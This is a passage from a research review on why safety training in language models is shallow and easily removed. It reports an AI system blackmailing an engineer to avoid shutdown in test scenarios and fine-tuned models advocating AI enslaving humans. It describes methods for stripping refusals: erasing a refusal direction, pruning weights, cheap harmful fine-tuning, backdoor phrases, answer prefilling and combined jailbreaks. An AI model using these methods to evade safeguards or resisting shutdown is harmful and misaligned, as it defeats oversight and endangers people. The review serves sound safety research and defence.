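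Bach and colleagues' main evidence is indirect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on. They also counted the tokens that the base model rated as more probable than the aligned model did. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, against 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Both measurements confirm that the alignment is shallow, but neither measures a gradient. The fall in the token count is also a little awkward, since one might expect more of the base model's preferences to remain later in the answer, where training had done less. Bach and colleagues attribute the early excess to competition between the base model's preferences and the new ones.

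Gradients could also fade for a simpler reason. Under the −log p penalty, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.2, the gradient is 0.8. After that opening, even a base model is likely to continue the refusal, and if it gives each further token a probability of 0.95, the gradient is only 0.05. On this reading, the two explanations are closely related, because the gradient fades when the demonstrations contain nothing difficult to predict after the first few words.

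### Is refusal a single direction?

At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. This list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and researchers have found directions that correspond to features such as sentiment, topic and language.

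In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a single direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages. They did this at many places in the network and kept the difference that controlled refusal best. In all 13 open-weight chat models they tried, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction stopped most refusals. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

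The researchers could also build the change permanently into the weights. The altered Qwen models answered 78% to 84% of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 7% to 9.5% for the originals. The altered Llama 2 70B answered 4.4% of the requests with its default standing instructions and 62.9% without them, and anyone who has the weights can leave the instructions out. Altering a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. The change did little harm to the models' other abilities. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9% before. But every altered model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

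Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect, and concede that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Later work suggests that the network represents harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from activations at the user's instruction and a refusal direction from those just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. In these cases the safety training failed at a late stage, after the network had registered the request as harmful. A developer who can read the activations might use the harmfulness signal to catch such jailbreaks.

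A model can also have more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained a direction to control refusal instead of computing it from averages. They found cones, which are sets of perpendicular directions where any mixture in positive amounts also controls refusal. Two perpendicular directions may still depend on each other, because later layers can turn a change in one into a change in the other. They therefore also tested whether intervening on one direction left the others unaffected, and still found several that passed. Their trained directions also lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average, so some of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from removing refusals.

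Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and only the style of the refusal differed. Erasing the safety direction was more selective. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

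These findings correct the original account of how refusal works, but refusals are no harder to remove. An attacker needs only one direction that works, and the simple average still gives one. Defenders have a harder task than the original account suggested, because protecting that direction would leave others exposed. We know less about how far any of this applies to the largest commercial models. Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to them, and the follow-up studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

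### A few per cent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested how much of the network is needed for refusals. They scored every weight in two Llama 2 chat models for its importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to ordinary tasks. They then deleted weights that mattered for refusals but little for ordinary tasks. Deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. They got a similar result by splitting each weight matrix into 4,096 simple components and deleting fewer than 100 from each.

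The sorting step was essential: accuracy fell to about 35% when the researchers deleted the weights most important for refusals without sparing those that also served ordinary tasks. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it properly, so refusals and ordinary tasks share some weights. Although 3% is a small share of the model, it is still about 200 million parameters in a model with 7 billion.

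An obvious defence is to freeze the weights that refusals depend on before further training. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After training on fifty examples, attacks succeeded 91% of the time with nothing frozen and 85% of the time with two thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing made a large difference only with ten examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safeguards, so freezing them would achieve little.

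The success rates Wei and colleagues reported are probably too high, because they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless. The comparison between frozen and unfrozen models is more trustworthy than either model's rate alone. They tested only Llama 2, since few other open models had received much safety training at the time.

### What happens when training continues

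The best-known demonstration that fine-tuning can remove safeguards is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service and Llama 2 7B Chat on their own machines. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table shows the share of answers rated 5.

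| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful text, written to weaken refusals | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

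The starting rates differ because each dataset was used with its own system prompt. The third row shows the highest rate among training runs of different lengths. Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. OpenAI and Meta had used thousands or millions of examples to build the safeguards.

Fine-tuning removes refusals this quickly largely because the alignment is shallow. In their 2025 paper, Qi and colleagues tracked Llama 2 as it trained on 100 harmful examples. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. An aligned model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the training loss and its gradient are largest on those tokens. From the first update, training therefore mostly changes the model's predictions for the few tokens on which the safeguards depend.

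Training on harmless data does less damage, and the amount depends on the model and the data. In the same 2025 experiments, the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 rose to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, but only to 3.3% after training on school mathematics problems. For Gemma 1.1 7B, the rate started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% after training on any of three harmless datasets. The 2023 study suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training that rewards only helpfulness may conflict with it. It also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches made the damage worse, which agrees with Kwak and colleagues' finding that careful settings can prevent much of it.

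Newer small models show the same kind of damage. After Bach and colleagues fine-tuned several on Dolly, harmful behaviour on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 25.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from zero to 24.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B, slightly more than the rise from zero to 21.4% in the older Llama 2 7B. In October 2026, *Can Native Safety Travel?* reported a smaller loss of safety in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. After ordinary safety post-training, fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised the model's average attack success rate by 11.58 percentage points, compared with 5.00 points for a copy that had also learned from a model with safety built into its pretraining.

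None of these models is close to the frontier. The success rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo are also a poor guide to the services companies sell now, since Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI their results before publication and expected changes. The finding that a small amount of training data can remove refusals is more durable.

### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect further training to remove alignment before other learned behavior. The argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A text to which a model assigns probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a collection of text well can also compress it well.

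Now suppose one model has to compress a huge pretraining collection, a small alignment collection and a little new data, and has limited capacity. Making room for the new data means compressing something else less well. To keep the total short, the model should protect the large collection, because a slight loss there costs many bits, and sacrifice the small one. Ji and colleagues derive a rule for how much each collection suffers:

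|D₁| · Δ₁ ∝ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment collections, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in KL divergence between the model and each collection. The rule resembles Hooke's law for two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more. If the pretraining collection is 100,000 times the size of the alignment collection, new data should disturb alignment on the order of 100,000 times as much as what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to spring back "elasticity".

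They tested two consequences. The first is that moving a model back towards its pretrained state should be easier than moving it away. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss also depends on how predictable each set of answers is, so it measures difficulty only indirectly.

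The other consequence is that a model with more alignment training should lose its safety faster when later training works against it. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training started out safest, but lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. If this held for frontier models, a developer could not make alignment last just by adding more of the same data, and the problem would grow with scale.

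The theorem is weaker support than the experiments. It describes a model trained on all three collections at once, whereas fine-tuning trains a model only on the new data. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the authors list as its main limitation. And it depends only on the amounts of data, so it cannot explain why ten harmful examples do far more damage than thousands of harmless ones.

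### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Besides removing refusals, further training can make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The training data contained nothing about ethics, politics or violence. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then stated that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived users. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a fuller account in January 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues.

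Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the *Nature* paper, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. The 20% applies to those questions and is not an estimate for everyday use. Because the fine-tuned model usually answered them acceptably, a developer who checked it with a handful of questions could easily miss the problem.

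*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in the controls, which were trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning itself nor exposure to insecure code was the cause. The effect depended on the examples showing an assistant quietly giving people something harmful.

This would make sense if a model is a blend of many kinds of writer, as Aydin and colleagues describe it. A malicious programmer is more likely than a careless teacher to put flaws in someone's code without telling them. Training on such examples would then give more weight to malicious writers in general, including their opinions on other subjects. In the terms of the proof by Wolf and colleagues, fine-tuning would raise α, the weight of the badly behaved part, whereas a jailbreak brings that part out for only one conversation. This explanation is a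 conjecture, and according to Nature Asia's English summary, it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all of this with no one watching. Removing the refusals costs a few dollars at most, and the developer can't withdraw or patch the copies afterwards, the way Anthropic did with Fable 5. Refusal training on such a model protects users who come across harmful material by accident, and perhaps deters people with no technical help, but it barely hinders someone determined to misuse the model.

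People disagree about how much this matters. Arditi and colleagues argue that publishing their cheap method did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models, because fine-tuning could already remove the safeguards. Wei and colleagues similarly point out that Meta had also released the base model of Llama 2, so anyone intending to misuse it had no need to break the chat version. Both arguments are sound defences of publishing the research, but they offer little reassurance about open models because they depend on the safeguards already having been weak. Arditi and colleagues expect the risk from misuse to grow as models become more capable. Ji and colleagues add that cheaper ways of reversing alignment would favour attackers, although they also say that open release lets outsiders find and fix weaknesses quickly.

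A company that sells fine-tuning is in a stronger position because it sees the customer's data, runs the training and hosts the resulting model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested several safeguards that such a company could use, and none was enough by itself.

OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers in 100 plainly harmful fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuning service's own screening stopped none of them. A stronger screen could catch more, since GPT-4 flagged all 100. But neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tool flagged any of the ten examples that weakened refusals without containing harmful text, and no screen for harmful content would stop a customer who used a harmless dataset such as Alpaca.

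Mixing safety examples into the customer's data worked better. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 1,000 safety examples cut the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the model's rate before fine-tuning.

The company can also test the model after training and refuse to release it if it fails. But a test might miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues built a model with a backdoor that gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the phrase but only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%.

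### Making safety training last longer

If alignment affects only the first few tokens of an answer, the natural remedy is to train the model to refuse later in the answer too. In 2025, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. The harmful opening was up to 100 tokens long half the time and was otherwise omitted. They also trained the model on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, to keep it as useful as before.

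The training changed the later tokens and made the model much harder to jailbreak. When the researchers supplied the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. For an automated search for jailbreak text, the rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. For repeated sampling under varied settings, it fell from 54.9% of requests to 11.3%. The model became slightly less useful, scoring 49.5 on a test of general helpfulness, down from 51.8, and its scores in knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

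Bach and colleagues also found large gains from this recovery training when they compared it with their own remedy, which penalises the model wherever the base model's preferences persist in a harmful context. On Llama 2, recovery training cut the success rate of harmful openings from 23.0% to 0.8% and of the automated search from 51.0% to 1.6%. Their own method cut these rates to 0.5% and 0.4%. After harmless fine-tuning, both methods scored 4.4%, compared with 21.4% for the untreated model. Recovery training, the older method, only adds the missing examples, yet it did nearly as well as the one designed around fading gradients, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the gradient explanation.

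The gradient-based remedy worked less well on newer models. It cut the success rate of harmful openings from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen 3 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Before the remedy, Llama 2, from 2023, was by far the most resistant of the four models, so a defence may look better on Llama 2 than it would on other models.

Recovery training has a more serious limit. Qi and colleagues found that it made the model slightly more durable under harmless fine-tuning, but that harmful fine-tuning still broke it. For that they designed a second remedy, which restrains the first few tokens while a customer's data changes the rest. In ordinary fine-tuning every token of an example counts equally. Under their constraint, the push on each token is multiplied by

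w = 2 / (1 + (π / π₀)^β)

where π₀ is the probability the aligned model gave the token, π is its probability now, and β sets how strictly the training holds that position in place. At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 from there on. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as before, w is 0.02 if it is one of the strictly held tokens, so it has almost stopped moving. For a token later in the answer, w is still 0.89.

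| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary and constrained | Gemma 1.1, ordinary and constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% and 4.6% | 81.6% and 1.9% |
| 10 examples with no harmful text, written to weaken refusals | 79.5% and 8.1% | 83.6% and 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with the secret phrase | 90.9% and 10.9% | 82.3% and 1.9% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% and 3.2% | 2.0% and 2.4% |

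The figures are attack success rates after training. The models still learned their tasks under the constraint. Llama 2 scored 50.1 on summarising with it and 51.7 without it, and lost more on mathematics, where its score fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. For a fine-tuning service, the protection is worth this loss in performance. The constraint doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train them with an ordinary objective instead. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers who knew about the constraint might find a way around it.

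Other methods of protecting a model during fine-tuning have done badly under harder tests. Bach and colleagues tested three: Vaccine, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA. On plain harmful requests, SaLoRA cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful behaviour after harmless fine-tuning from 25.5% to 8.1%, and Safe LoRA cut it to 11.0%. But when the testers supplied a harmful opening to the model's answer, between 69% and 74% of attacks succeeded under all three methods, compared with 47.4% for a model that had not been fine-tuned. Applying the gradient-based remedy after fine-tuning lowered the rate to 44.5%. A fine-tuned model can evidently go back to refusing plain requests and still be more likely to comply when its answer is given a harmful opening.

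Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect weights that anyone can download. During training, the developer simulates an attack by briefly putting a copy of the model through harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the original so that the copy learns as little as possible from it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues described early work of this kind on small models as a promising direction. TAR, the best-known method for larger models, followed in 2024. Its inventors reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas Llama 2's ordinary refusals had lasted about six. A team from Princeton and Google then retested it and found that fairly modest changes to the fine-tuning settings could break the protection.

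That failure resembles the failure of refusal training on unfamiliar prompts, since the developer can simulate only some of the attacks that people will try. An attacker who has the weights can also make unlimited attempts and train for as long as the budget allows, so the developer can at best make the attack harder. It could be much harder against a model that never learned the harmful material in pretraining, because the attacker would have to teach it the subject as well as remove its refusals.

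## Why refusal training fails on unfamiliar prompts

A prompt's newness can't by itself explain why a safeguard fails on it, because a language model also translates sentences it has never seen. Yet critics often treat it as conclusive that refusal training can't cover every prompt people might type.

### The coverage argument

LeCun gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argues that because people ask similar questions, a developer can collect good answers to "80% or whatever" of what users will ask and fine-tune the model on them, and the model has enough capacity to learn them all. But the training prompts are a tiny subset of all possible prompts, and what people ask has a very long tail. However the model is trained, someone can find a prompt unlike anything in the training set, and the model will "spew complete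 nonsense" in response. LeCun concludes that the system becomes a giant lookup table.

Refusal training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a million training examples cover one part in 10^94 of them. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber the examples in any training set.

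But the same calculation applies to everything else a model does. If models behaved properly only on prompts closely matching those in the training set, as the lookup table suggests, they would also fail at almost every ordinary request. Fridman asked LeCun whether he meant the exact prompt, and then what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break the system. LeCun didn't give a fraction. His examples were a prompt with a random-looking string of characters added, which is a real way of jailbreaking models, and a question with a few words swapped into another language.

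LeCun's argument makes two claims. The first, that some prompt will break the training, is hard to deny. Proofs by Wolf and colleagues and by Su and colleagues support it, and they don't depend on how many prompts the training covered. The second, that the long tail of unfamiliar prompts makes the model unreliable in use, depends on how far refusals generalise. A model that fails on one in a million of the prompts people naturally write is very safe for those people, but an attacker searching for failures can still find many.

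### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Researchers still start from the account in *Jailbroken* (Alexander Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which names two causes of failure.

The first cause is known as competing objectives. A developer trains a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, for example by adding harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. The model follows those instructions because its training penalised refusing harmless ones. Once the answer has begun that way, pretraining makes a sudden refusal unlikely, and safety training has done little to change how the model predicts later tokens.

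The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is far more varied, so a model learns skills that safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4, for example, could read instructions written in a common computer encoding. Its safety training probably contained no such text, and it complied with some encoded requests that it refused in plain English.

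Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labelled the answers by hand. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own adversarial testing, so safety training had been meant to fix these cases.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request as written | 3% | 0% |
| Most effective public role-play prompt | 75% | 9% |
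| Restrictions on how the model may word its answer | 25% | 16% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Strongest combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one method succeeded | 100% | 100% |

On another 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the strongest combination got harmful answers to 93% of the requests from GPT-4 and 89% from Claude.

Two control experiments support the idea of competing objectives. When the researchers reversed the restrictions on wording, so that they invited a refusal, neither model gave a single harmful answer. An attack that asked GPT-4 to open its answer in a particular way succeeded 22% of the time, but only 6% when they replaced the opening with a neutral greeting. (Claude resisted both versions, so that comparison says nothing about Claude.)

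The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The encoding attack got a harmful answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo only 3% of the time, and 91% of the model's answers were unclear because it couldn't read the request. GPT-4 could read it, which made it vulnerable. Role-play worked better on the smaller model, where the best prompt succeeded 97% of the time. A more capable model can therefore be less vulnerable to some jailbreaks and newly vulnerable to others.

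Claude's results on role-play prompts show the limits of narrow training. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and the most popular public jailbreak prompt, which worked on GPT-4 three quarters of the time, never worked on Claude. But Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format. It had apparently learned to refuse the format, which is much less useful than learning to recognise harm. Other methods still worked on Claude, and at least one succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

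Patching one technique at a time is even harder because attackers can combine techniques. A developer who had patched 20 of them would still face more than a million possible combinations. On Claude, three of the simple methods tried separately broke at most 17 of the 32 requests in total, a figure that assumes no two worked on the same request. A single prompt that combined the three broke 21. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because safety training didn't cover the combination.

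Wei and colleagues conclude that scaling up won't solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the developer optimises, including the KL penalty, so a larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because safety training has to cover each new skill the model gains.

The two causes that Wei and colleagues propose can be hard to tell apart. Strange restrictions on wording put a model's aims in conflict, but they are also rare in safety training, so the same attack could succeed for either reason. Wei and colleagues concede that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for such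 failures as "insufficiently understood".

### Thirty-two models under the same attacks

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. It used five standard collections of harmful requests, 56 known jailbreak techniques and 4.6 million queries.

In their most informative experiment, they added the same text encouraging the model to comply to either the end of the user's message or the start of the model's answer. At the end of the message, it raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points for models answering directly and 2.8 points for models that reasoned first. At the start of the answer, it raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. For one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.6% to as high as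 96.5%.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the content of safety training. The model learns to judge harmful text in the user's message, but it rarely has to judge words already in its own answer. Refusals therefore generalise to new wording in the user's message, but not to nearly the same wording when it appears in the model's answer. If the model worked like LeCun's lookup table, refusals would fail in both cases.

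People using an ordinary chat window can't write the start of the model's answer, but some companies let software developers do so. On one set of requests, adding this text raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 83.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%, although Anthropic's interface accepted the added text, so model developers can evidently reduce this weakness. GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the rate also hardly changed for GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model. The likely reason is that OpenAI's interface does not treat supplied text as the start of an answer.

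In most of the model families Li and colleagues compared, larger versions were easier to attack, though Gemma showed the opposite trend. Three models released between July and September 2025 were also less safe than Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year old. Li and colleagues suggest that the differences between families reflect how much each developer invests in safety.

The role-play prompt that Claude v1.3 resisted every time was already among the most popular on a public jailbreak site in April 2023. In the new tests, it succeeded 100% of the time against four models released in 2025, including Gemma 3 27B and Ministral 3 14B. Developers could have trained against this prompt, which had been public for about two years or more, so the long tail of unfamiliar prompts doesn't explain these failures. Some of what critics count as evidence of an inherent limit looks more like neglect by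 developers.

Mismatched generalisation persists even in models whose developers took more care. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking was the second safest model in the comparison, yet encoded text multiplied the success rate of attacks against it by 4.4.

#### Reasoning and distillation

The three safest models all reason before they answer, and Li and colleagues credit reasoning with a significant safety advantage. But the developers of these models also did other things differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A fairer test compares the same models with and without reasoning, and the results of that test are mixed.

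Reasoning helps most when an attacker has supplied the start of the answer. On one collection of prompts, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time with reasoning switched off and never with it on. The model can apparently detect partway through that its response is becoming harmful and change course. Across all 32 models, reasoning lowered the success rate of the strongest version of this attack by 5.8 percentage points.

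Without any supplied text, models seemed less safe when they reasoned, mostly because they sometimes produced harmful reasoning before an acceptable answer. Li and colleagues tested four models on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that includes jailbreaks, and counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. The models gave unsafe responses to 16.3% of the requests when they reasoned and 9.3% when they didn't. Counting only the final answers, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%. The problem is therefore much smaller than the 16.3% rate suggests for a company that hides the reasoning from users, but anyone running an open-weight model can read all of it.

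A model can become less safe when it learns to reason from another model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. After DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate of attacks that add text to the user's message rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on one collection. This was the worst case, and some distilled models became more resistant to the same attacks. But Li and colleagues found that distillation generally made models less safe, much as harmless fine-tuning does, and argue developers should treat safety as a constraint during these later stages of training.

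### What an attack success rate measures

The same model can look almost invulnerable or almost defenceless when judged by a single attack success rate. Ma, Wang and colleagues (*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, 2026) applied 30 jailbreak techniques to each of 100 harmful requests. Their report came out in the same month as Li and colleagues' comparison, and both teams tested GPT-5.2.

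| What counts as a failure of GPT-5.2 | Rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer to a request with encouraging text added | 0.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Unsafe answer to a standard harmful request | 7.7% | Ma and colleagues |
| Unsafe answer, averaged over 30 jailbreak techniques | 45.7% | Ma and colleagues |
| Request that fell to at least one of the three strongest techniques | 63% | Ma and colleagues |
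| Request that fell to at least one of all 30 techniques | 94% | Ma and colleagues |

GPT-5.2 was the most robust of the five language models that Ma and colleagues tested. Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8 did not withstand all 30 techniques on any request.

Part of the spread comes from the attack budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

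1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. Real attempts are not independent, because when one technique fails on a request, others tend to fail on it too. At the average success rate against GPT-5.2, 30 independent techniques would all have failed on about one request in 100 million, but they actually all failed on six in 100. This calculation therefore overstates how quickly repeated attempts succeed, but a success rate still means little without the number of attempts.

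The results also depend on which judge scored the answers. Ma and colleagues used an automated classifier for the average over all answers, but for the last two rows of the table they used whichever judge the inventors of each technique had used, which ranged from lists of refusal phrases to other language models. Their classifier labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so at least 26.5% were labelled as both refusals and unsafe. In some of these, GPT-5.2 probably declined and then helped anyway, but the share is suspiciously large, and the classifier may have been wrong about many of them.

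Counting a request as a failure if any technique succeeds also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers at random, there is a 45% chance that it will flag at least one of 30 safe answers to the same request. The 94% figure may be too high for this reason. Li and colleagues took a majority vote of nine judgements by the same classifier, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones. *Jailbroken* used hand labelling, which avoided automated errors but counted any answer on the right topic as harmful, even if it was too inaccurate to be useful.

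Finally, an attack's success rate depends on whether the attacker adapts. The 56 techniques in the larger comparison were ready-made prompts from existing test sets, so they did not respond to the model under attack. Ma and colleagues found that fixed templates of this kind had limited success against commercial models, while techniques that rewrite the attack over several turns based on the model's replies remained effective throughout. A low success rate on a fixed set mostly shows that the model resists attacks its developer already knows. For example, the most popular role-play prompt of its day never succeeded against Claude v1.3, but an attacker who could choose among methods succeeded on every request.

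### Teaching reasons instead of cases

The results so far leave open whether better training could make safe behaviour generalise further. The most encouraging evidence comes from a failure that involved no jailbreak, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional workplace scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. In the scenarios, the model acted on its own through software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations like these, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

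Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation like those in the test and did not give in. The average rate of misbehaviour on three kinds of test scenario fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

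The researchers then tried training data much less like the test. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The model takes no action and has nothing at stake. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved the model as much as the 85 million tokens had. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, where training directly against the scenarios had not helped.

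Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. Claude reviewed each conversation in the advice data and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose back to 19%. More varied training data also helped. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary conversations containing harmful requests, the model's behaviour in the scenarios improved faster during training, even though the model had no use for the tools.

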